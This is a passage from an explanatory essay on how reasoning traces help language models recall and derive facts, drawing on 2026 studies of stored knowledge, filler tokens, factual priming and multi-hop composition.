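He, Fan and colleagues (2026) ask in *Ceiling of a Task* what a given model can do without its trace. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any fixed number of passes through a network can reach. They prove that a model whose trace is replaced with text that does not depend on the trace's content, such as filler, cannot exceed this ceiling, however it was trained.

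One test task is like following five cups through a long series of shuffles, with 60 possible final arrangements. The researchers put the accuracy ceiling for long inputs without notes at chance. For circuits in TC⁰, that ceiling must depend on the unproved belief that TC⁰ is smaller than P. Small transformers that wrote down the arrangement after every shuffle solved the task at every length tested, up to 128 shuffles. When the researchers erased these notes, accuracy fell to chance. On two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME, erasing the reasoning trace lowered open models' accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. Reordering the trace's sentences did not lower accuracy, but scrambling its tokens was as harmful as erasing it. Nobody knows the ceiling for these problems, so the drop shows that these models relied on their traces, but not that every model would have to.

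The theorem is consistent with the case where repeating "Let me think." was enough to get Pennington's year right. Finding one stored date need not take many sequential steps, so the ceiling for that task may be high, and filler still gives the model extra computation. A chain of lookups does take sequential steps, because the model needs each answer before it can look for the next. This may partly explain why models such as Gemini 3 Pro do worse on three-hop questions than on two-hop ones when they answer without written reasoning, though a third hop also adds another fact to get wrong.

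The safe is a less clear case than the cups. A large enough network could test all the primes up to 90 side by side, so the theorems do not show that a model needs a trace to factor 8051. For much larger numbers, even a trace may not help. Pomerance reports that factoring a hard 20-digit number was barely possible in 1970, and that the record in 1996 was 130 digits, set using computers and much better methods than trial division. If the owner had picked a number with several hundred digits, the weights would still determine the code, but a model using those methods would not find it in a trace of any practical length.

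### Why mathematical truths fall outside the inequality

The owner of the safe could have chosen a different code, but 83 would be the smaller prime factor of 8051 whatever anyone had chosen or written. Finzi and colleagues point out that in Shannon's theory information comes only from things that vary at random, so a fixed mathematical truth contains none. Its uncertainty is zero, and so is its mutual information with anything else. For such a truth, the data processing inequality reduces to zero being no greater than zero, so it gives no reason to think that a model cannot discover new mathematics by reasoning.

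Shannon's theory uses ordinary probabilities, which give every logical consequence of the axioms a probability of 1. It therefore leaves out the uncertainty people often have about mathematics, which is the puzzle of deduction again. Someone who has not yet done the division, for example, might reasonably give 83 a probability of one in sixteen. Usable information is a better measure of what that person lacks.

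AlphaZero, a program that Google DeepMind built to play board games, shows how much a system can gain in this way. It learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself, and became stronger than any human player. Finzi and colleagues observe that, under the standard theories, it learned almost nothing, because the rules and the learning method both have short descriptions. Yet its weights hold megabytes of information about openings, tactics and the value of pieces. AlphaZero gained all this in training, when its weights could change, but what it learned followed from the rules, so the same method could not have taught it who won last year's world championship.

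### How observation raises the limit

The data processing inequality applies only while everything the model uses comes from its weights, the question and unrelated random numbers. If the model searches the web or runs an experiment, it receives an observation, O, that F can affect directly. The limit on its answer then becomes:

I(F;W | question) + I(F;O | W, question)

The second term is the information the observation adds for someone who already has the weights. Suppose the top-shelf boxes are numbered 1 to 4, and the model finds in the catalogue that the letter is in an even-numbered box. That leaves two boxes, so the observation adds one bit and the model can now pick the right box 50% of the time.

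An observation helps only if its likely result depends on the fact in question. Xu and Yu suggest asking the student for (−3)². She should answer 9 if she knows the rule, −9 if she misplaces the minus sign and −6 if she multiplies −3 by 2. A tutor who asked for (−2)³ instead could not tell whether she knows the rule or misplaces the sign, because she would answer −8 either way.

An observation can also be more informative when a model combines it with a stored fact. Suppose the archivist tossed one coin to choose the left or right drawer for a letter, and another to choose the drawer for a diary. The model's weights store that the diary is in the left drawer, which reveals nothing about where the letter is. A note in the catalogue records only that the two are in different drawers. By itself, the note also reveals nothing about where the letter is, but a model that reads it can infer that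 the letter is in the right drawer. The search supplied one new bit, and the model needed both the stored fact and an inference to use it.

In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) also treat the inequality as an upper limit, below which better methods can make more of the available information accessible. They argue that a system which keeps improving itself needs some outside check, such as an experiment or a program that verifies proofs. An experiment can add information, as when someone opens box 2, reports that it is empty, and so tells the model something about the letter that reasoning could not have produced. A program that verifies a result, such as a calculator confirming that 83 × 97 is 8051, adds no information in Shannon's sense, but it still helps a model that sometimes multiplies incorrectly.

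## Experiments on recalling stored facts by reasoning

A model's weights can contain a fact that the model gets wrong when it answers at once, and information theory allows a reasoning trace to recover it. Measuring how often this happens requires experiments that test separately whether a model has stored a fact, whether it can produce the fact when asked, and whether reasoning makes a difference. Two overlapping teams, both centered on Google Research, ran such experiments in 2026.

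### How to tell that a fact is stored

Calderon and colleagues collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, a major source of training text for language models. One is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. The researchers had a language model write ten tasks for each fact and used web searches to discard questions with more than one possible answer.

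Two of the ten tasks test whether the model has stored the fact. In one, the model has to continue the Wikipedia passage from the point where Paterson's name would appear. In the other, it gets the same passage followed by a question asking for the name. The fact should be easiest to reproduce here because the passage, which doesn't reveal the name, resembles the context in which the model probably learned it. If the model succeeds at either task, the researchers count the fact as stored.

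Four more tasks test whether the model knows the fact, which is a stricter standard. In two of them, the model must name the bassist, with the question phrased once in the wording of the article and once as a person might ask it in conversation. In the other two, the model is given Paterson's name and must name the band. A model knows the fact only if it can answer all four. The remaining tasks are multiple-choice versions of these questions.

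The researchers tested 13 models with and without reasoning, and collected eight answers to each question. A model passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were correct. Another language model graded the answers, which numbered about 4.5 million. A different model also graded a sample of 4,160 answers, and the two graders agreed on 98.2% of them.

Each fact then falls into one of five profiles, depending on whether the model stored the fact and whether it knew it. The table gives the share of facts in each profile for four of the models. Gemma 3 27B is a smaller Google model, with 27 billion weights.

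| Profile | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored, known without reasoning | 72.2% | 61.6% | 45.0% | 36.2% |
| Stored, known only with reasoning | 14.9% | 21.5% | 19.2% | 8.6% |
| Stored, not known even with reasoning | 10.9% | 12.2% | 26.9% | 31.6% |
| Not stored, not known | 1.6% | 4.0% | 8.4% | 23.1% |
| Not stored, known only with reasoning | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

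These figures depend on how well the test detects stored facts. A passage about a Glasgow band might help a model guess a name it never stored, which would make the stored share too high. The smallest model, with one billion weights, reproduced only 14% of the facts, so the passages do not make most answers obvious. But larger models may be better at guessing from context, which could account for some of the difference between small and large models. The test can also miss a stored fact if neither task gets the model to produce it.

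### How many facts reasoning recovers

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of them without reasoning and 11–12% with it. So when one of these models gets a Wikipedia fact wrong, it has usually stored the fact but failed to recall it.

In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models had stored but could not recall directly. It helped much less with facts they had not stored. The share of these that became known is 5–20% in the paper's text, but 5–15% in a chart caption and in the researchers' August 2026 summary. The paper's results for individual models support the wider range. GPT-5-mini, for example, had not stored 17.2% of the facts, and it came to know 3.2% of all the facts through reasoning alone, which is about 19% of those it had not stored.

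The contrast suggests that reasoning mostly helps a model recall what it has stored, though it does not prove this on its own. A model that never stored one fact about an obscure band has probably not stored much else about the band, so it would have little from which to derive the answer. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this problem but still favor recall as the explanation, because each question asks for a single fact and needs no chain of deductions. That seems right for most of the facts, since about 96% of those that GPT-5 knew only with reasoning were ones it had stored.

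Larger models store more facts, but their recall does not improve as much. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share of facts neither stored nor known fell from 85% to 23%, while the share stored but not known even with reasoning rose from 13% to 32%.

The table slightly overstates the benefit of reasoning, because a fact that a model knew without reasoning stays in the top row even if the model got it wrong with reasoning. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) calls such reversals "thinking-induced hallucination." It suggests that when a model is unsure of a fact, a long reasoning trace adds no evidence and may lead the model to mix up two people or build on a loose association.

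### Rare facts and reversed questions

Reasoning helps most where direct recall is weakest. The researchers compared popular facts, from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages, with rare facts, from the least visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a small difference. But without reasoning, it could recall 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored and only 63.3% of the rare ones. Reasoning added 11.3 percentage points for popular facts and 20.1 for rare ones.

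Models also often fail to recall a fact when a question reverses the direction in which they learned it, which Berglund and colleagues called the reversal curse in 2024. For example, a model that has learned who a band's bassist is often cannot name the band when given the bassist. Without reasoning, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of questions about stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Reasoning narrowed this gap from nine points to two.

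In the multiple-choice versions, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models had stored the link between the two names in both directions and had trouble only recalling it. But a model could also recognize the right answer without having stored anything that leads from Paterson to the band. If Love and Money is one of the four options, the model can check who played bass in each band, which is the direction in which it learned the fact.

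A reasoning trace might help in the same way, by letting the model list candidate bands and check each one. The model would then recall a stored fact about a band's bassist and make a small inference from it to identify the band. The test counts this as recall because both questions concern the same fact.

### The same model with reasoning on and off

Gekhman and colleagues studied how reasoning helps language models recall facts. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which all let users switch reasoning on or off. The weights are the same in both modes, so any difference in the answers must come from how the model uses what it has stored. The researchers took 1,000 difficult short-answer questions from SimpleQA-Verified and another 1,000 questions from EntityQuestions. The questions from EntityQuestions all ask who wrote a book, whom a person married, which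 company makes a product or which label represents a musician.

They measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. A model with a 10% chance of being right on each attempt has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@10 of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The measure therefore shows which answers a model can produce, even if it rarely gives them.

Reasoning improved pass@k for every model on both sets of questions, and the gap persisted up to 100 attempts and often widened. If reasoning had only made fairly likely answers more likely, the gap should have narrowed with more attempts, because the model would eventually have given those answers without reasoning too. On SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning nearly doubled the pass@k of Qwen3-32B in some cases. The researchers describe the additional answers as "effectively unreachable" without reasoning, although a model might have produced some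 of them in another thousand attempts.

Gekhman and colleagues cite an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Inside-Out* (2025), which found that a model can encode a fact and still fail to produce it in a very large number of attempts. They call this hidden knowledge and suggest that reasoning makes some of it available.

To compare models, the researchers combine the results for all values of k into one score, Ω:

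Ω = Σ k × [(pass@k with reasoning − pass@k without) ÷ pass@k without] ÷ Σ k

The sums run from k = 1 to k = 100. The expression in square brackets is the proportional improvement from reasoning, and it counts for more at larger values of k. Values of k above 50 carry about three-quarters of the weight, so Ω mainly reflects what a model can produce in many attempts, not how much reasoning improves a single answer.

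Weaker models had higher scores, which the researchers take to mean that these models have more hidden knowledge. But the score measures proportional improvement, which would also tend to make it higher for weaker models. A rise from 10% to 15% counts as much as one from 40% to 60%.

Breaking complicated questions into parts does not seem to explain the gains. In SimpleQA-Verified, 903 of the 1,000 questions require only one step. Reasoning helped no more on questions labeled as needing several steps or some reasoning than on the rest, though there were too few of these questions to rule out a moderate difference.

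### Whether more varied guessing explains the gains

A model can also achieve a high pass@k by guessing, since enough different guesses will eventually include the right answer. If reasoning only made a model's guesses more varied, pass@k would rise even though the model had recovered no stored facts.

Calderon and colleagues tested this by looking at how consistently the models were right. If a model gets none of its eight answers to a question right without reasoning and two right with it, more varied guesses could explain the improvement. But they could not explain a rise from two correct answers to seven, because the model would have to give the same answer repeatedly.

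In six models that their developers had trained to reason, reasoning increased both the number of questions they got right at least once and the number they got right nearly every time. More varied guessing therefore cannot fully explain the improvement in these models. The six were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash from Google, and GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2 from OpenAI.

More varied guessing may explain much of the gain for other models. Developers had not trained three Gemma 3 models to reason, so these models reasoned only because the prompt told them to. They then got more questions right at least once but fewer right consistently, as would be expected from more varied guessing. GPT-4.1, which also reasoned only when prompted, improved modestly on both measures. The researchers suggest that recalling facts by reasoning may depend on training to reason, but they note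 that the models also differ in size and training data.

Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is not one of the six models, for all their experiments on how reasoning aids recall. The best evidence that reasoning did more than vary the model's guesses is that its accuracy on a single attempt rose, even when its trace contained no information. More varied guesses help when a model's most likely answer is wrong but hurt when it is right, so they do not generally make a single answer more accurate.

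### What a trace without content can do

In the experiment that included the Pennington question, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning traces with repetitions of "Let me think." On SimpleQA-Verified, the model's accuracy on a single attempt was 20.6% with reasoning off and 26.2% with this filler. On EntityQuestions, the filler raised it from 45.7% to 55.4%.

The filler contained nothing about the questions, so it could help only by giving the model more computation before it answered or by putting it in reasoning mode. Developers may train a model mostly with reasoning on, so it might answer better in that mode whatever its trace contains. To separate these explanations, the researchers tried a trace with "Let me think." written only once. The model did worse than with the long filler, so the extra computation must have helped. On the Pennington question, the model gave a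 wrong year after the single phrase and the right one after the repeated phrase.

On SimpleQA-Verified, Ω generally rose as the filler grew to 2,048 tokens, then fell at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. No length of filler did as well as the model's own reasoning.

On a single attempt, however, filler came close to ordinary reasoning. The model's accuracy with filler was 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and 55.4% on EntityQuestions, compared with 27.9% and 56.9% with ordinary reasoning. The comparison is rough because the figures for ordinary reasoning come from another part of the paper, which removed a few dozen questions from each set. Still, it suggests that most of the improvement in a single answer came from computation that the model did not write out. The written reasoning seems to have mattered more over many attempts.

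Filler also helps some other models, at least when they have to combine facts. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that on a task called 2-fact addition, 50 dots raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%, and counting through 50 numbers raised a Kimi model's from 27.3% to 35.6%. A large Qwen model did not improve on this task. Filler helped only if it came after the question, which makes sense because a model cannot work on a question before it appears.

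### What related facts add

Gekhman and colleagues found that the model's own traces mostly list possible answers, describe searches that the model cannot run, or mention facts related to the question, and rarely contain logical derivations. The researchers suspected that writing down related facts makes the answer easier to recall, an effect they call factual priming. Thinking about old classmates can bring back a teacher's name in much the same way.

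To test it, they had a language model extract the facts from each trace. They then removed any statement that only repeated the question, and any that identified the correct answer, or the answer the model had given, as the answer to the question. They gave the remaining facts to Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning off and asked the question again.

A list of facts also makes the input longer, which could help by itself. The researchers therefore compared it with filler of about the same length, a repeated sentence saying that the context contained no factual information. The model did considerably better with the facts. It did better still when reasoning was on and the list replaced its reasoning trace. On EntityQuestions, this worked as well as the model's ordinary reasoning and used far less text.

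The answer could still have leaked into the list, because the researchers had kept statements that mentioned it without linking it to the question. When they removed every statement that mentioned the answer, the model did somewhat worse but still much better than with filler, so leaks do not explain most of the benefit.

More varied guessing is harder to rule out as an explanation here. The facts came from many different traces, so the list could change between attempts, while the filler was always the same. Different lists might lead to different guesses, which would raise pass@k even if no list made the right answer easier to recall.

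In one example, the researchers asked the model who the tenth king of Nepal was. With reasoning off, it wrongly answered Jitari Malla. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The researchers then removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth king and gave the model the remaining facts with reasoning off. It again answered correctly. When given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

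Gekhman and colleagues call this a classic example of priming, but it may also involve derivation. The model may have stored the fact that Birendra was the tenth king and recalled it with the help of the list. Or it may have stored only who succeeded whom and worked out who was tenth by listing the kings in order. The experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities, because in both cases the other nine names make the answer easier to produce.

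Related facts can also mislead a model if it has made them up, which the same researchers tested separately.

### Training models to recall

If reasoning can recover stored facts, training might make models better at it. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) first tested whether models already reason as well as they can when answering factual questions. Adding the instruction to "think step-by-step" for four models that reason by default raised accuracy on two sets of closed-book questions by an average of 0.8 percentage points. Preventing three of the models from reasoning lowered accuracy by an average of 6.9 points.

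They contrast this with mathematics, where the instruction slightly lowered the accuracy of three models. They attribute the difference to developers having already trained models to reason well about mathematics, but not about facts. However, GPT-5.2, the strongest of the four, improved on mathematics too, from 90.4% to 91.6%, so the contrast does not hold for the model where previous training should matter most.

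Ma and Hewitt then trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a reward. The model wrote a trace and an answer for each trivia question. It received the full reward for an answer that exactly matched the reference and half the reward for an answer that contained the reference, with a small penalty for using the wrong format. The reward did not depend on the content of the trace.

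Accuracy on new trivia questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. The training also raised accuracy on other kinds of questions, from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions (questions people typed into Google) and from 25.5% to 27.6% on HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts). On the harder SimpleQA, accuracy rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, which could be chance. Training the model to imitate its own successful traces raised trivia accuracy only to 63.8%.

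The trained model's reasoning did not look consistently better. In one example, the model was asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*. Before training, it considered Rabindranath Tagore and settled on "Abdul Hamid." After training, its whole trace was "Answer: Rudyard Kipling." Its traces were slightly longer on average, but on questions it had previously got wrong and now got right, it often reached the answer sooner. Ma and Hewitt suggest that the right reasoning for recall may be whatever brings out the memory, whether or not it makes sense to a human reader.

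The training may therefore have improved direct recall as well as reasoning. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) show that reinforcement learning can improve direct recall without any written reasoning. They trained three small models to answer factual questions immediately, and removed any test question about a fact that appeared in the training questions. The accuracy of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions rose from 30.2% to 46.4%. Prompting the models to reason, without this training, improved accuracy less and did not always improve it.

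Training mostly turned answers that the models already gave occasionally into their first choice. On Natural Questions, the models often did as well in one or two attempts after training as they had in 16 or 32 before it, and the difference had largely disappeared by 256 attempts. When the correct answer had not appeared in any of 128 attempts before training, the trained models still gave it 6–13% of the time. Yang and colleagues point out that a model may have stored a fact even if it fails to give it in 128 attempts.

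Whether a model needs to reason to recall a fact depends partly on its training. GPT-5 could recall about a fifth of the Wikipedia facts only by reasoning, but further training might allow a model to recall many such facts without it. Needing to reason does not show that the fact is complicated or that the model has to work it out.

### Other and later models

The percentages in these experiments apply to the models tested. Calderon and colleagues tested versions of Gemini 2.5, Gemini 3, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemma 3, and Gekhman and colleagues tested two Gemini 2.5 models and Qwen3-32B. All of these models were behind the leading ones by the end of 2026. Newer models may recall more facts directly, or recover a larger share by reasoning.

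A broader comparison suggests a smaller average benefit. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 201 models, some released as late as April 2026, on questions in seven tiers, from well-known facts to very obscure ones. Li excluded questions whose answers a model could work out by a rule. Reasoning raised accuracy by about two percentage points. The benefit was greatest in the third and fourth tiers and disappeared in the seventh.

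Li's experiment used different questions from the earlier ones and did not separately test whether a model had stored each fact, so it does not directly check their results. But the pattern fits the view that reasoning aids recall. Most models recall the best-known facts without reasoning, and many have probably not stored the most obscure ones, so reasoning should help most with the facts in between. The large benefit that Calderon and colleagues found for rare facts is compatible with this, because their rare facts came from Wikipedia and Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly all of them, whereas even the best models answered only 22–28% of the questions in Li's most obscure tier correctly.

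Li also found that models are especially likely to make up dates. When asked for the year something was founded, they answered wrongly 37–47% of the time, compared with less than 1% for questions about capitals. A plausible year is easy to guess, so one correct answer to a question like the one about Pennington is weak evidence that a model recalled it.

### A new answer on old grounds

A model that recovers a stored fact resembles Lackey's driver, who passed the roadworks but formed no belief about them until his friend asked. His answer was new, but his grounds for it came from what he had seen the day before. Similarly, if Gemini 2.5 Flash had stored the year of Pennington's induction, its answer of 2018 was new, but any support for it came from the texts in which the model learned the date, not from the reasoning trace.

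By Miyazono and Tooming's standard, this kind of recall does not generate justification, because the model had the support before it reasoned. But a reliabilist can still count it as an improvement. GPT-5 could recall about 62% of the Wikipedia facts without reasoning, and about 84% counting those it could recall only with reasoning. Someone who relies on its answers to such questions has good reason to leave reasoning on, even if the reasoning supplies no new evidence.

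The driver's case differs from the model's in two ways. He had no opinion about the roadworks before his friend asked, while the model gave a definite wrong year with reasoning off. He could also remember the scene, which would give him some reason to trust his answer, and the model's trace about Pennington contains nothing comparable.

A trace may be full of true statements that give no reason to believe the answer. Writing that Pennington was a chemist might help a model recall when the Hall inducted her, but it is not evidence that the year was 2018. In the list of Nepalese kings, however, the first nine names do help to show who was tenth, if they are right and in order.

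Calderon and colleagues used only facts that they took to be true, so whenever a model recovered what it had stored, its answer was correct. But models also learn falsehoods from their training texts, and nothing in these results suggests that reasoning recovers only the truths. If a model had learned a false claim about broccoli from the *National Enquirer*, better recall would make it repeat the claim more reliably.

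## What reasoning can establish that was never stored

Much of what reasoning adds to a model's factual answers is better recall. But a model can also combine facts, estimate from general patterns or construct a proof to reach answers that were not stored in its weights. How well supported such an answer is depends on the method.

### Two dates and a comparison

A model can work out whether Pennington died before Berners-Lee was born by recalling the two years, 1952 and 1955. Suppose it recalls each year correctly nine times out of ten and its mistakes are independent. It then has both years right 81% of the time, but it gets the order right more often than that, because many mistakes, such as putting Pennington's death in 1950, don't change the order. If the question is how many years passed between the two events, almost any mistake makes the answer wrong. A derived answer can therefore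 be more or less reliable than the facts it is derived from.

A model may also recall both facts but fail to combine them. Press and colleagues named this failure the compositionality gap in 2023 (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*). The gap is the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong even though it can answer both of the underlying single-hop questions.

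In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) measured how often models fail to combine facts they know, using questions about dates, such as whether the telephone or flight came first. They counted a question only if the model gave each date consistently when the wording varied and could answer each part of the question on its own. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-8B made no mistakes on 17 questions about two events, while another small model, DeepHermes-3, got 47% of 19 wrong. When Qwen3-8B had to rank four events, it failed 13 times out of 14. Letting the models write out their reasoning cut failures to between a third and a fifth of their earlier level. The samples are small, but they show that a model can have every fact it needs and still benefit from writing out its reasoning.

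These questions are about real events, so a model's training data might contain the answer. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "the United States" because her name and the country often appear in the same texts, without working out the year.

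### Teaching a model separate facts

Balesni and colleagues ruled out this kind of shortcut by inventing the facts. They trained four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on statements about fictional couples, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 couples, the training also included the combined question (here, where Russ's spouse was born), answered both with and without written reasoning. For another 243 couples, the combined question appeared only in the test.

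The models answered the single-hop questions perfectly. They also did well on combined questions they had never seen when they had a reasoning trace, but no better than chance without one. This is the clearest evidence that a model can derive a factual answer by reasoning, because no text had stated the combined fact for the model to store, and the trace contained the step that led to the answer.

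Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, also found that models fail to combine facts when they answer without a reasoning trace. They trained small models from scratch on short biographies of 100,000 invented people. The models could answer about 97% of questions about one person's birthday or employer, but only 1–2% of questions such as when someone's closest friend was born. Adding training sentences that combined facts about some of the people raised accuracy for those people to as much as 76%, but did not raise it for anyone else. The models had apparently learned associations about particular people rather than a general way of combining facts.

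### Why writing the middle step helps

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in how models represent the person who links the two facts. Learning that Russ's spouse is Hay teaches a model to produce "Hay" as an output. To find out where Russ's spouse was born, the model must then start another lookup from Hay, and the internal pattern that produces the name may not work as a starting point. Once the model has written "Hay" in its trace, the name becomes ordinary input, and the second question is no harder than the first.

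An experiment on small transformers supports this explanation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained eight-layer networks on facts made of abstract symbols. When a question required two facts, the lower layers correctly identified the middle item that links them. But in training on single facts, the lower layers had already found the answer, so the upper layers had learned only to output it, not to look up a second fact. When the researchers changed the design to pass the network's output back through the same layers, the network could combine facts it had never combined in training. A written step has much the same effect, because the model processes its own words from the first layer up.

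Zhang and colleagues also found that the second fact mattered more than the first. The networks could answer a new two-hop question if the second fact had served as the second step in other training questions, even if the first fact had never been combined with anything. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B the favorite programming languages of fictional people, such as Scala, and then asked who created a person's favorite language. Averaged over many such questions, the model was right about 20% of the time without a reasoning trace, although nobody had ever connected these people with the answers. It knew the second fact only about 65% of the time, so 20% is a substantial share of what was possible. Zhang and colleagues' finding may explain this result, because the second fact came from ordinary text, in which people often refer to things indirectly. Karmim and colleagues conclude that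 a model must have seen a person in a combined context before it can combine facts about that person without a reasoning trace. That seems too strong, since Llama had never seen the fictional people in such a context.

Larger and newer models need the trace less. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-hop questions right without written reasoning, while Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Models did better when neither fact depended on the other. On sums such as the atomic number of uranium plus the age at which the mathematician Euler died, Gemini 3 Pro got 89% right and Claude Opus 4.5 got 86%. The Pennington question has this simpler structure, because a model can look up both years at once and then compare them. A leading model that answers it without a trace may therefore still have derived the answer.

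No model in that test did much better than chance on four-hop questions. But internal and written reasoning can work together. *Physics of Language Models* points out that a model that takes two steps internally for each one it writes could in principle reason twice as deeply with a trace of the same length.

### Why small steps beat a direct guess

The links in a chain are often only probable. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, explain why chaining can help even then. They start from the idea that texts tend to be local, meaning each covers a few closely related things. An encyclopedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but few pages mention the climate of France's capital. A model asked about that climate can answer more easily once it has written "Paris."

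Suppose that A affects C only through B. The probability of C given A is then

P(C|A) = Σ P(C|B) × P(B|A)

where the sum runs over the possible values of B. The model has seen A with B, and B with C, but never A with C. Prystawski and colleagues prove that an idealized learner in this position does better by going through B. The learner balances fitting its data against treating all outcomes as equally likely, so with no data on A and C together, its direct estimate is an even split.

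For example, suppose A makes B 90% likely, and C is 90% likely if B is true and 10% likely if it is false. The correct probability of C given A is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. If the learner is slightly too cautious about each link and uses 86% and 14% instead, chaining gives 0.86 × 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.14, or about 76%. The errors in the links carry over to the conclusion, but 76% is still much closer to the correct answer than the direct estimate of 50%.

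The researchers then trained small transformers on samples from ten artificial networks, each with 100 variables that could be 0 or 1. In each network, they chose 25 pairs of strongly related variables and never showed both members of a pair in the same sample. Writing out intermediate variables made the models' estimates for these pairs more accurate, but only if the training samples had shown groups of variables that affected one another. The intermediate steps made little difference when each sample showed nearly all the variables. They did not help when the variables in a group were unrelated, because the models had learned no reliable links to chain together.

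Irrelevant intermediate variables did not help either. Repeating "Let me think." was enough to improve Gemini 2.5 Flash's recall, but for these small models the trace had to contain the right steps. When two variables had appeared together in training, the models estimated the relationship between them almost perfectly without intermediate steps.

These estimates were averages over ten traces. A single trace is riskier because the model may fill in a middle step with something merely probable and then reason as if it were certain. In the example above, if the model happens to write that B is false, it will go on to treat C as unlikely, although C is likely. This problem does not arise when the middle step is a correctly recalled fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, because that fact is the same in every trace.

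### Correct answers to facts that were not stored

Derived answers should also appear in the experiment by Calderon and colleagues, among the few facts that a model had not stored but knew with reasoning, which the researchers call "inference without encoding." They turned reasoning off when testing for storage to keep the model from deriving answers.

The researchers regard this category as less reliable than recall because some of these answers may be educated guesses or stored facts that the test missed. They say that relying on it may encourage hallucinations, false statements presented as fact. They also found a few facts that a model had apparently not stored but could give *without* reasoning. They attribute these cases, which made up less than 0.5% of the total for every model, to chance or grading errors. An error rate of that size could account for all of Gemini 3 Pro's 0.3%.

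It could not account for GPT-5-mini's 3.2%. Random luck could not either, because a model had to get all four questions about a fact right most of the time. An educated guess is harder to rule out, because a model that makes the same plausible guess every time will pass whenever that guess is right.

Models may be able to derive more than these small numbers suggest, because Calderon and colleagues deliberately chose facts that are hard to guess and tested one fact per question. For example, nothing else a model knows about Scottish pop music implies who played bass in Love and Money. Much more follows from stored facts when the question is a comparison, a count or a calculation.

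### Estimates from general patterns

Suppose someone asks a model when Mildred Kowalski, a switchboard operator in Ohio, was born, and the model has stored nothing about her. It can still reason that Mildred was a popular name in the early twentieth century and that automatic exchanges later replaced most operators. If, say, 40% of the women who fit this description were born in the 1910s and 95% before 1940, "the 1910s" may be the best single guess, but believing it outright would be unreasonable because it is more likely to be wrong than right. It would be reasonable to believe that she was born before 1940, though it is less clear that the model, or anyone who reasoned in the same way, could know it.

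A high probability may not be enough for knowledge. Someone with one ticket in a fair lottery of a million has excellent reason to believe that she will lose, but many philosophers deny that she knows it before the draw. One explanation is that she would have believed the same thing if her ticket had been the winner. Similarly, if Mildred had been born in 1955, the model would still have said "before 1940." A year recalled from a text about Mildred is different, because if she had been born in another year, the text would probably have given that year instead. This may be why a recalled date can count as knowledge even if a model's recall of dates is right less than 95% of the time.

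That explanation cannot be complete, because people do know some things about individuals from general patterns. Anyone who won an Olympic medal in 1936 was born before 1930, and one can know this about a particular medalist without having read about her childhood. The difference seems to be that six-year-olds do not win Olympic medals, whereas some women called Mildred were born after 1940. An estimate can amount to knowledge when the pattern behind it has no realistic exceptions. Otherwise it is at best a reasonable belief about the individual, though the model may still know that most women called Mildred were born before 1940.

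A reliabilist may still count the belief about Mildred as justified because 95% of such beliefs are true. But that result depends on how precise the answer is. The model can make a poor guess reasonable by giving a wider range. Reasoning for longer cannot do this, because it adds no information about a contingent fact beyond what the weights and the question contain.

When the small models of Prystawski and colleagues could not work out how two variables were related, they estimated from how common each value was overall. That is sensible without better evidence. But if a language model does the same and writes just "1914," readers can't tell its estimate from a recalled date.

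### A proof that nobody had

A proof supports a claim much more strongly than an estimate does, and it can produce knowledge that is new to everyone. The Riemann hypothesis, conjectured in 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof as correct.

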